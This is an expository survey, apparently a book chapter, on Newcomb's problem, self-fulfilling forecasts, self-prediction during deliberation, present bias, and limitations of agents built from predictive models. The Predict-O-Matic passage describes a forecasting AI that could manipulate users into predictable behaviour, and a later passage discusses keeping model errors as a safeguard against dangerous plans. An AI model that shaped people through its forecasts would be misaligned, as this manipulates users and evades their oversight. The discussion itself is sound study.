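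Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant for a different reason. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. One-boxers assume that the predictor fixes how its forecast depends on the choice, while two-boxers assume that the choice is statistically independent of the forecast. Except in special cases, these assumptions can't both hold, even if the predictor is often wrong. Neal replies that a two-boxer needn't assume statistical independence, which would mean the predictor does no better than chance. She can accept that her choice is evidence about what is in the box and still deny that it affects the contents. Neal's reply seems right, and it means that the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory remains.

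### What the player knows about herself

The probabilities *a* and *b* must be the player's own, given everything she knows, and they can differ greatly from an outsider's statistics. In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people are in a group where 5 per cent one-box, and the other 20 per cent are in a group where 55 per cent do. The predictor forecasts the more common choice in each group. It correctly identifies 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers, so for a player who doesn't know her group, *a* − *b* is about 0.63.

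If she knows her group and the predictor's rule, she already knows whether the box is full. Then *a* and *b* are either both 1 or both 0, and evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in a published story about a philosophy student whose predictor asked only whether she was a philosophy student. She knows that nearly all her fellow students two-box, so she can work out that her box is empty.

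Functional and evidential decision theory can also differ when the predictor relies on group membership. A forecast based on someone's height and birthplace doesn't model her reasoning, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion it is more like the lesion than like a calculator doing the same sum. A functional decision theorist could therefore take both boxes even when *a* − *b* is large.

Neal thinks that realistic predictors would work from such groups and that players should two-box against them. In Neal's view, a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. The player then couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would cause the box to be filled or left empty. Against such a predictor, even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

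In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied programs that learn the value of each action from experience. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the program's probability π of one-boxing and puts 10 in the opaque box with that same probability, while the clear box holds 5. The average payoff is 5 + 5π, so the program does best by always one-boxing. But for any fixed π, the action it happens to take doesn't affect the chance that the opaque box is full, so two-boxing appears to be worth 5 more. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a program keeps exploring and settles on a policy, it can settle only on two-boxing. If the predictor instead forecast each action with a fixed accuracy, the problem would become an ordinary learning task.

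### A predictor that trusts self-descriptions

Suppose the predictor asks the player what she will do and believes her. It is then only as accurate as her self-report. If 95 per cent of players do what they said they would, the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Said "one box" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Said "both boxes" | $0 | $1,000 |

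The player does best by saying that she will take one box and then taking both, which pays $1,001,000. She gets the same amount if she sincerely expects to take one box but gives in to temptation and takes both. If she expects to take both but changes her mind and takes only one, she gets nothing.

On the causal view, she should say "one box", because that causes the box to be full, and then take both boxes, because her choice can't empty it. She should do the same under evidential decision theory if she remembers what she said. Suppose all one-boxers and a tenth of two-boxers said "one box". An outsider who knows only her choice has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, but she knows the box is full, so for her both are 1. If she answered a questionnaire years ago and has forgotten her answer, her choice is evidence of what she wrote, so under evidential decision theory she should one-box.

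For a functional decision theorist, the right choice depends on how she produced the answer. If she can say "one box" whatever she means to do, the forecast doesn't depend on her later decision, and she should take both boxes. If she can only report honestly, and does so by working through the later decision in advance, her report is a model of that decision. She then has reason to one-box, because if she were going to take both, she would have had to say "both boxes".

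A predictor that checks self-descriptions is harder to exploit. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert. She offers a lift in return for $1,000, payable in the city, where she can't enforce the promise. She detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. According to both causal and evidential decision theory, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying once in the city. Hitchhikers who follow either theory and know themselves well therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. A functional decision theorist would pay, so they can promise honestly and usually get the lift.

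If being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver judges true and false promises equally accurately, being someone who pays has the higher expected value once her accuracy exceeds about 0.50025. If the driver instead believes everybody, making a false promise is best.

### Agents that can simulate their predictor

An agent can also end up with less money by knowing too much about the predictor. In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, the agent has enough computing power to work out a weaker predictor's forecast. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whatever the forecast is. The predictor can't simulate the agent step by step, but it can follow this simple argument, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't calculate the forecast might have one-boxed and received $1,000,000.

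*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two versions of the problem in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor can search every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can examine only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent can't complete the predictor's search, but it can prove that the predictor will be right. It therefore proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, takes one box and gets the money.

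The other version swaps the two kinds of search. The agent can carry out the predictor's whole search, but its weaker axioms don't let it prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. It works out what is in the box and takes both boxes, as the predictor foresaw. The agent did better when it could prove that the forecast would be correct than when it could calculate the forecast, though one could argue that an agent is right to two-box if it can't establish that its predictor is reliable.

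Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev with a similar result. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each gets that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. Otherwise they get nothing. A human who knows the other player is a powerful predictor writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1.

One response is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation, before taking any particular observation into account. Soares and Fallenstein recommend this because an agent that chooses policies can still respond to what it sees when that is useful. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time,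 an agent that would leave the $1,000 in that case, but takes it if the second box is empty, averages $990,010, while an agent that always takes both boxes averages $11,000.

The policy requires the agent to leave the $1,000 even after seeing that the other box is full. Causal and evidential decision theorists both consider this a mistake, since by then the agent has nothing to gain from it. But both kinds of agent would commit to the policy beforehand if they could, and an evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold. An AI system that can rewrite its own code can easily make such commitments, as *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out. Soares and Fallenstein add that a causal agent would rewrite itself only to deal with future predictions. It would see no benefit in one-boxing against a predictor that had already copied its original code.

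An agent that can simulate its predictor can learn the forecast just by thinking, so choosing a policy before making any observations isn't quite enough. The agent also has to choose before it has thought the problem through. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a way to do this with a logical inductor, the betting-market algorithm from the previous section. The agent selects its policy using the inductor's early beliefs. At that stage the agent hasn't worked out the forecast and still expects it to match whatever policy it picks, so one-boxing looks best. The post calls the method "just a dirty trick". It works only if the agent chooses after it has understood how the forecast depends on its policy but before it has calculated the forecast.

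## A forecast that its subject can read

The predictor in Newcomb's problem keeps its forecast secret until the player has chosen. Forecasting is harder if the subject learns the forecast before acting, because the subject may then act differently.

The philosopher Amanda Askell gives an extreme case in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy. One of their subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If he learns that someone thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if he learns that they think it is less likely than that, he does. The machine is just as accurate about Bob as long as he hasn't seen its prediction. The researchers now ask it what Bob will do if they show him its prediction.

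Neither "yes" nor "no" can be right, because Bob refuses after reading "yes" and acts after reading "no". A perfect machine would do no better. The researchers could use it to correctly predict in private what he will do after reading either forecast, but that prediction would always contradict the one they show him.

Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that can't all be true: one process predicts every process accurately, another always does something other than what it is predicted to do, and the second receives the first one's prediction. The halting problem in computer science has the same structure. There, people give up the first assumption and accept that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. In the grandfather paradox, they usually give up the second and conclude that a time traveller can't kill his own grandfather. It is hard to believe that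 Bob couldn't defy a prediction he has just read, so the first assumption seems the one to give up in his case too. Askell doesn't find this very worrying, because the unpredictable cases are ones in which the prediction affects what it predicts.

### Forecasts that stay true once announced

Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster announces, and *f*(*p*) the chance that the subject acts after reading it. The forecast is accurate when *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. For Bob, *f*(*p*) is 1 when *p* is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Since *f* takes only the values 0 and 1, only those forecasts could be accurate, but *f*(0) = 1 and *f*(1) = 0, so no accurate forecast exists.

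If *f* is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, at least one accurate forecast exists. The difference *f*(*p*) − *p* equals *f*(0) at *p* = 0, which can't be negative, and *f*(1) − 1 at *p* = 1, which can't be positive. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and at that point *f*(*p*) = *p*.

Bob has no fixed point only because he switches abruptly from acting to not acting at a forecast of 0.5. Suppose he reads numbers a little carelessly, so that his chance of acting falls steadily from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate, though the researchers learn very little from it.

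Most people respond less violently. Suppose the translator reads her publisher's forecast of whether she will work this weekend, and

*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*.

If he announces that she certainly won't work, she is stung and works with probability 0.9. If he announces that she certainly will, she relaxes and works with probability 0.3. Her probability of working falls linearly as his forecast *p* rises, so the forecast is accurate only when *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5625.

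The publisher could also find this number by trial and error over many weekends. If he announces 0.9, she works on 36 per cent of them. He corrects the forecast to 0.36, and she works on 68.4 per cent. The next two corrections bring the figure to about 49 and then 61 per cent. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at 0.5625. The same method fails with the careless Bob. Near 0.5, each correction makes the error fifty times larger, and the forecasts soon swing between 0 and 1.

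A forecast can also encourage what it predicts. Suppose a news outlet announces the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives *p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0, so forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate. If the outlet starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting its forecast to match what happens at similar banks, it announces

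0.6, 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899, 0.972, 0.998

and so on towards 1. Had it started at 0.4, the same corrections would have led to 0. Even a first forecast of 0.51 rather than 0.49 decides whether the banks suffer runs. Every later step is an honest response to the evidence, and the outlet ends up with an almost perfect record. The record alone doesn't reveal that the forecasts helped to cause the runs.

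### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a forecasting system whose designers want it to be as accurate as possible. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the system ends up interfering with the world in ways they didn't intend. People act on its answers, so "If it says stocks will rise, they'll rise."

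The story also raises the possibility that such a system would make people more predictable, even if nobody designed it to manipulate them. Someone might often ask the system what they are going to do, and tend to do what it predicts if they can see how. The system would learn which predictions work best as suggestions, and the person's behaviour would become more regular and so easier to predict.

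In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), John Maxwell argued that a forecasting system wouldn't make self-fulfilling predictions by default, because it would treat itself as one more object in the world and couldn't know its forecast before finishing it. Commenters objected that if developers train a system on events that its own forecasts influence, they will favour versions that find fixed points (forecasts that remain accurate after influencing the outcome), because those versions score better. Training only on events that the forecasts couldn't have affected avoids this pressure.

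Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a system could reach a fixed point without a model of itself. Its users might keep asking the same question, each time giving it fresh data that includes its last forecast. Each answer then corrects the previous one, as in the bank example. Two systems that receive each other's forecasts could also reach a fixed point.

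A system might also believe that some other forecaster is always right. If it imagines that forecaster announcing a result and people responding in a way that prevents it, the imagined future contradicts its belief. The system then revises the imagined announcement and works out the new response, repeating this until the announcement comes true in the imagined future.

Maxwell suggests asking the system what would happen if everybody ignored its forecast, and then what would happen if people took a particular action. Bob's machine can already answer the first question well. The answer doesn't predict what people will do after reading it, but they may not need that prediction if they only want to know what to prevent.

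### Choosing which forecast to make true

When several forecasts would come true, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one of them. Demski's *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory", treats the choice among them as a decision problem. One of its examples is the railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall. Anyone who wants to catch the train should believe they can, and the belief will then be true.

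An agent of this kind starts with a view of how the world would respond to whatever probabilities it adopted, rather than with fixed probabilities. This view plays the role of *f*. The probabilities the agent settles on must be a fixed point, and if there are several, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility. An agent that could influence the bank in the last example, and wanted to prevent a run, would settle on a probability of 0.

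The theory might even make a separate notion of action unnecessary, because choosing an action would be the same as choosing a forecast. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is the probability the robot assigns to the motor running. The robot can then turn the motor on by becoming certain that it will run.

However, the robot would have to learn how its motor responds, and Demski doubts that it always could. Suppose there are two fixed points, a good one and a bad one, and the robot gives a lot of weight to a false hypothesis that rules out the good one. It settles on the bad one, where the true and false hypotheses predict the same thing, so nothing the robot observes can count against the false one. The agent that never takes the $10 is in much the same position.

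Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. If the robot forecasts 0.9, the motor runs 97.2 per cent of the time, which favours hypotheses that push the forecast closer to 1. If it forecasts 0.51, the motor runs 51.5 per cent of the time, which pushes the forecast away from 0.5. The robot can therefore learn to use the attracting points, 0 and 1. A reviewer of the post thought this was enough, and sketched how an agent could learn which of two devices it controls when the other behaves like a fair coin.

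Demski is less satisfied, because an attracting point may be terrible. In one example, a news network reports honest forecasts of bank runs, and when more than one forecast would be accurate, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. But each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than forecast, so the reporters keep raising the numbers. The executives tell them to cut every forecast by 10 per cent. The forecasts are then no longer accurate probabilities, and viewers who notice the cut can reverse it.

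People's beliefs about their own abilities may have several fixed points too. Someone who thinks they can improve is more likely to practise, and so to improve, while someone who thinks they can't may never try. *On decision-prediction fixed points* recommends choosing the most productive of these beliefs. This is good advice only if the belief would bring about the result. A commenter on the post pointed out that someone can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else.

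Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful outside predictor can control an agent by choosing which of the consistent forecasts to announce. In the bank example, a forecaster could announce either that a run is certain or that there will be none, depending on which outcome they want. Either forecast would come true, so checking its accuracy wouldn't expose the manipulation.

But the agent's pattern of responses determines which forecasts are consistent. If someone would do whichever of A or B they are told they will do, the forecaster decides the outcome. If they would do A whatever they heard, only "A" can be accurate. Bob's pattern leaves no accurate forecast, so a forecaster who will only make accurate forecasts can't tell him one. An agent therefore does best to settle how it will respond before it hears a forecast. This is harder for a crowd of depositors, because each of them has reason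 to withdraw if the others will.

### Whether people can predict a choice they are still making

Askell notes that Bob could be both forecaster and subject if he were good at predicting his own actions and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicted. Some philosophers would say he couldn't make such a prediction, because someone who is still deciding what to do can't properly assign a probability to doing it.

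*Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) separates two versions of this claim. On the weak version, a person who is choosing doesn't give any option a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, the person doesn't give the options probabilities at all. The main defenders of the strong version are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi.

Spohn argued in 1977 that the probabilities people assign to their own choices play no role in deciding what to do. A diner choosing between red and white wine needs to know what each is likely to lead to and how much she would like it. In the usual formula, the expected value of an act A is the sum, over the possible states S, of P(S given A) times the value of doing A in S. The probability of A doesn't appear. The philosopher James Joyce believes that people can have these probabilities, but agrees that "I am likely to do this,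 so I should" is always a fallacy.

Bob is a counterexample to Joyce's "always". Askell argues that if Bob enjoys defying predictions, he can reasonably consider what he or anyone else expects him to do. Spohn's point holds for ordinary choices like the diner's, where the forecast doesn't affect how good the wine is. Even there, as Hájek argues in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, the diner can be uncertain about what she will order, and a probability can describe that uncertainty whether or not it helps her decide.

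Spohn's other argument concerns bets. Philosophers often measure a person's probability for an event by the price that person would pay for a bet on it. If $90 is a fair price for a bet that pays $200, the probability is 0.45. Rabinowicz illustrates why this seems to fail for a person's own acts. Suppose someone prefers B to A, but would do A for a gain of more than $4. She would buy a bet on A that costs $10 and pays $15, since she can do A and gain $5. She would refuse one that costs $4 and pays $6, because the gain is only $2. Both bets have the same ratio of price to payout, so her choices don't reveal a probability.

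This assumes she is certain that she will do A if she takes a good enough bet on it. Rabinowicz objects that such certainty about one's own rationality conflicts with even the weak version of the claim. He also considers an argument that needs only a high probability, but finds that it would prevent people from assigning probabilities to their own future choices too, and Levi accepts that they can do this.

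Levi (2007) uses bets differently in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b* and is offered a bet on choosing *a*. She can take the bet and then choose *a*, so she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. If her betting rate measures her probability, she must be certain that she will choose *a*. But Levi holds that an option she is certain not to take isn't available to her. Then only *a* is available, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should use probabilities for her own options. He calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned," but doesn't say that having them is incoherent.

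Rabinowicz had objected to an earlier version of this argument. He argued that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Levi replied that his agent has no such doubt, because she controls both the bet and the act and can choose them as a pair.

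That seems right, but it makes the bet a poor measure of what she believed before anyone offered it. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But he imagines that if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would still be awake at 5 a.m., pounding his pillow. The bet changes what it is supposed to measure, as an announced forecast can.

Hájek also rejects Levi's step from certainty about choosing rationally to certainty about which option one will choose. The agent may still be working out which option is rational. Being certain that she won't do something also doesn't make her unable to do it. A diner at a restaurant that serves shots of petrol can be certain that she won't order one, even though she could.

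He thinks that people who are deciding often have good evidence about what they will do, including their past choices and a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. Suppose someone is choosing between job offers from two universities, and one raises its salary offer by $10,000. They will naturally think they are more likely to go there, even if they haven't decided. Banning probabilities for one's own choices while deciding would also rule out probabilities for some other events. If a man's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq instead of Italy, then while he was choosing, he couldn't have a probability that she will worry.

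Hájek describes a model by Brian Skyrms in which an agent deliberates by revising the probabilities she assigns to her own acts. She starts with a probability for each option, raises the probabilities of options that look better than her current mixture of options, and repeats this until the probabilities settle at a kind of fixed point, which is her decision.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of this dispute is about words. A detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it, and is now considering new evidence, has no settled probability until she has finished thinking. They see nothing alarming in someone similarly having no settled probability about their own choice while they are making it. They also defend a stronger point about responsibility for one's choices. If a landlady asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast, he has to decide.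 If she then asks whether he expects to order toast today, she has in effect repeated the question. Liu and Price allow that he may remember an earlier estimate, or have a phone that predicts his order, but they don't count either as part of his deliberation.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that even certainty about a choice needn't prevent someone from making it. She distinguishes the question of whether one *will* do something, which calls for evidence, from the question of whether *to* do it, which calls for reasons for doing it. Answering the first doesn't answer the second. If neuroscientists put a chip in someone's brain and promise to make her decide to take a walk at lunchtime, she may be sure that she will go, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to.

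In a more ordinary case, a woman completely trusts her best friend, who is confident that the woman will adopt a child. The woman hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them that way, her confidence in the prediction can only grow. Hieronymi points out that an outcome can be certain and still depend on one's decision. Nor does uncertainty make an outcome depend on one's decision, as when a genetic condition may or may not turn into a fatal illness.

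Her paper doesn't discuss Levi or Spohn, but if she is right, Levi can't assume that an option is unavailable to someone who is certain not to take it. Her argument is persuasive for the cases she calls happy, in which people predict that they will do what they also think they should. Certainty can do harm when an agent judges its options by conditioning on acts it knows it won't take, as in the five-and-ten problem. The woman considering adoption instead weighs the reasons for adopting separately from the evidence that she will. In Hieronymi's unhappy cases, people predict that they won't do what they have reason to do, as with a professor who has strong reasons to write a review but knows that he will put it off.

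## Planning for a later self that one predicts wrongly

A professor who knows he will put off writing a review can decline to write it. But people often overestimate how reliably they will follow through on their plans, and two economists have measured what this costs gym members.

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the billing and attendance records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. At two of the clubs, a new member could pay by the month, by the year or by the visit. The monthly contract usually cost $70 to $85 a month and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. The annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year unless the member renewed it. A pass for ten visits cost $100, so a monthly contract at $80 saves money only for someone who goes more than eight times a month.

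Gym members who chose the monthly contract and paid the full fee themselves went an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. That works out at $17.27 a visit, and 80 per cent of them would have saved money by paying $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they paid.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and asked those who used a health club how often they expected to go the next month. The average answer was 9.5 times, while the average in the New England records was 4.17. These were different people, so the comparison doesn't show how wrong any one member was. But the forecast is consistent with the contracts members chose, since someone who went 9.5 times a month would be right to pay $80. When asked to suppose they would go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the ten-visit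 pass.

Members were no better at cancelling. Monthly members paid more than annual members for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to be enrolled after 14 months. On average, they waited 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract, which cost them $187, although cancelling took only a letter or a trip to the club. Those who paid the most per visit also tended to wait longest, which suggests that the two mistakes have the same cause.

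### Naive and sophisticated planners

Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A present-biased person multiplies all later costs and benefits by a factor β that is less than 1. Suppose β is 0.5, and a visit to the gym takes effort worth 6 and brings health benefits worth 10 later. On Monday, a visit on Tuesday is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 to her, so she wants to go. On Tuesday the effort is immediate, and the visit is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, so she stays at home.

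What she expects on Monday depends on her self-model. A sophisticated planner knows that her β is 0.5 and expects to stay at home. A naive planner thinks that her β is 1 and expects to go. A partially naive planner believes that her β is somewhere between those values, and in this example she expects to go if she believes it is above 0.6.

A sophisticated planner might also buy the monthly contract, because free visits give her later self one less reason to stay at home. The delays in cancelling are therefore better evidence of naivety than overpaying is. Suppose that cancelling takes a member effort worth $15 and saves her $1 a day, and that β is 0.7. The effort feels like only $10.50 if she leaves it until tomorrow, so waiting a day spares her $4.50 and costs her at most $1. A naive member waits, sure that she will cancel tomorrow, and makes the same calculation the next day. A sophisticated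 member realizes that she will be tempted to wait again tomorrow, so she compares the effort of cancelling now with the savings she would lose over a much longer delay.

DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long each kind of planner would take if the effort varied a little from day to day. Naive members with a β of 0.7 took more than 60 days on average, about as long as the real members. Sophisticated members took less than 15 days, even with a β of 0.5.

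Members might instead have overrated their efficiency at getting chores done, rather than their self-control, or sales staff might have steered them towards the monthly contract. One group of members had heard of the cheaper option, because their health insurer listed both a $6 fee per visit and a discount on membership. Those who chose the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit. This counts against the idea that staff simply hid the cheaper option, though they could still have pushed people to sign.

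*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) describes how a naive planner could learn from experience to predict his behaviour well, yet remain naive. In the model, a person remembers what he did but not why, and he interprets his past actions as those of someone more patient than he is. A smoker who smokes more than he expected explains this by concluding that smoking helps him concentrate, and the belief makes him smoke even more. Eventually his forecasts match his behaviour, and an economist who tested only his forecasts would call him sophisticated.

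His mistake appears when circumstances change. He may correctly predict that he will keep smoking during a stressful period at work, but wrongly expect to quit once the stress ends. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested this "apparent sophistication" directly. They point to a payday loan study in which experienced borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to a change in incentives.

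### Professor Procrastinate

A person who correctly predicts their own failings still has to decide what to do about them. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter posed this problem in 1986 with the story of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. He is able to accept and write the review, which would be the best outcome. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. This would be worse than declining, which would let the editor ask somebody else.

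Suppose that a professor's review is worth 10, someone else's is worth 5 and no review is worth 0. If he declines, someone else will write it. If he would write the review with probability *p* after accepting, accepting is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better than declining only when *p* is above 0.5. A naive professor who believes that *p* is 0.9 expects accepting to be worth 9, so he accepts. If *p* is really 0.1, accepting is worth only 1, and he would have done better to decline.

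Jackson and Pargetter conclude that the professor ought to decline, because what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do later. Philosophers call this view actualism. Their opponents, the possibilists, hold that he ought to accept, because he is able to accept and write the review. If he accepts, as possibilists advise, and then behaves as expected, the editor gets no review. But actualism seems to excuse him from a duty because of his own bad habits.

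White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, finds a similar tension in how people think about their own conduct. A friend who has come into a lot of money says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks the friend is treating his conduct as something to speculate about when it is his to decide.

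Yet ignoring such predictions can also be irresponsible. Suppose you ought to ring your mother on Mother's Day, provided you are kind to her, but you know from earlier calls that you will say something cruel. Arguably you shouldn't ring. But you could ring and be kind, so not ringing can look like avoiding responsibility for what you say. Spohn and Levi's objections to predicting a choice one is still making don't apply here, because the prediction is about a later choice.

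White concludes that people may use such predictions, but may not take advantage of an expected failing to pursue interests that they would have had to set aside if they were better people. The professor could therefore decline in order to spare the editor a missing review. But he couldn't count the free weekends as a reason to decline, because he would have had to give them up to write the review. This restriction seems right, and it separates the professor from the gambler, who does nothing to protect the money from himself.

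The professor could also underestimate himself. Suppose he has changed and would now write the review with probability 0.8, but he puts the probability at 0.3 because of his past failures. He declines, so he gets 5 instead of an expected 8, and he never learns that he would probably have written it.

### The three-card game

A machine can also underrate its later self because its forecast of its later moves describes somebody else. Developers can turn a model that predicts behaviour into an agent by having it do whatever it predicts a successful player would do. For example, a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves can play chess by making those moves. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that such an agent can play badly even if the model predicts its training data perfectly.

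In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times in a row. Three diamonds always score 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart scores 1 half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence scores 0. The best strategy is therefore to choose three diamonds.

The model learns from players who choose every card at random. Half of them open with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more diamonds and win. The other half open with a heart, and half of those win. So among all games, 1/8 are wins that open with a diamond and 2/8 are wins that open with a heart. If the developers now ask the model for the opening card of a winning game, it gives a diamond a probability of

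P(diamond | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 2/8) = 1/3.

This is the correct answer about the random players, but it leads to poor play. If the model opens with a diamond, it plays diamonds from then on, because no random player ever won from there in any other way. A diamond opening is therefore a certain win for the model. It still mostly opens with a heart, because random players usually spoil a good start. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, meaning that the agent chooses as if a less competent player were going to make its later moves.

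Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes the problem. The model wins every game it opens with a diamond but only half of those it opens with a heart, so discarding the lost games doubles the odds of a diamond opening in each round of retraining.

| Rounds of retraining | Odds of diamond to heart | Chance of opening with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
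| 1 | 1:1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2:1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4:1 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal strategy in any game with a fixed number of moves that ends in a win or a loss, as long as the model starts by giving every possible move some probability. If none of the random players had ever opened with a diamond, the odds of that opening would have started at zero, and doubling them would have left them at zero.

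They also tested the remedy on noughts and crosses. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, had it imitate winners against an opponent who moved at random, and then retrained it twice on its own games. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second, although it had moved first in all the retraining games. However, a measure related to the incoherence fell after the first round of retraining and rose again after the second. This doesn't contradict the theory, which implies a fall only in the long run, but the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by removing the incoherence.

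### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

An agent that imitates others can also draw wrong conclusions about the past. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, an expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and always trades accordingly. The records include each trade and its profit, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly learns that a purchase by the expert means the share will rise. Without the expert's knowledge, the model has to buy or sell at random when it imitates the expert. After buying, it treats its own purchase as evidence that the share will rise. It therefore always expects a profit, but makes one only half the time.

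Ortega and other researchers analysed this error, known as auto-suggestive delusion, in 2021. It could explain some of the false statements that language models make. Asked who wrote a research paper, a model might guess "Maxwell" at random. The name then becomes part of the text that the model continues. In its training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model continues as though Maxwell were known to be the author.

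Douglas and colleagues deliberately produced the delusion with a simulated padlock that opens when its 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, but the last five change. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code and so never set a switch wrongly. It could learn the first ten digits, but had to guess the rest. Since the experts' last moves had always opened the lock, it was confident that its own guesses would too.

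The researchers measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. Someone who is certain of an event that has a one-in-four chance has a divergence of 1.39. The model's divergence was also 1.39 before retraining, and it fell to 0.18 after retraining on its own attempts, many of which had failed. The model found the right code in 16.3 per cent of games before retraining and 17.1 per cent after, so its play hardly improved. It still could not determine the last five digits, but it had largely stopped predicting that its guesses were right.

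Douglas and colleagues used toy models and left tests on full-scale language models to later work. They expect both errors to fade as developers train models further on their own outputs, which is already a standard part of turning a language model into an assistant. They also suggest that developers might keep the errors on purpose, to prevent a powerful model from carrying out dangerous multi-step plans. This safeguard would be fragile, because the same further training would tend to remove it.

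In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) builds a remedy for the delusion into the theory of an ideal agent. The agent treats its actions as "interventions, not evidence" and updates its beliefs only on how the world responds. Under this rule, the imitating trader would learn nothing about the share from having bought it, and would have to wait to see how the price moved.

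### Agents designed to predict their own actions

Theories of ideal agents usually start from AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones more weight, and searches through all possible futures for the best plan. No computer can run it. AIXI needs no self-model, because it assumes when planning that it will choose perfectly at every later step.

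Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, considers many policies that it might be following, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its past actions well. For each action *a* that it could take after a history *h*, it calculates

Q(*h*, *a*) = the reward it expects if it takes *a* now and then acts as its self-model predicts.

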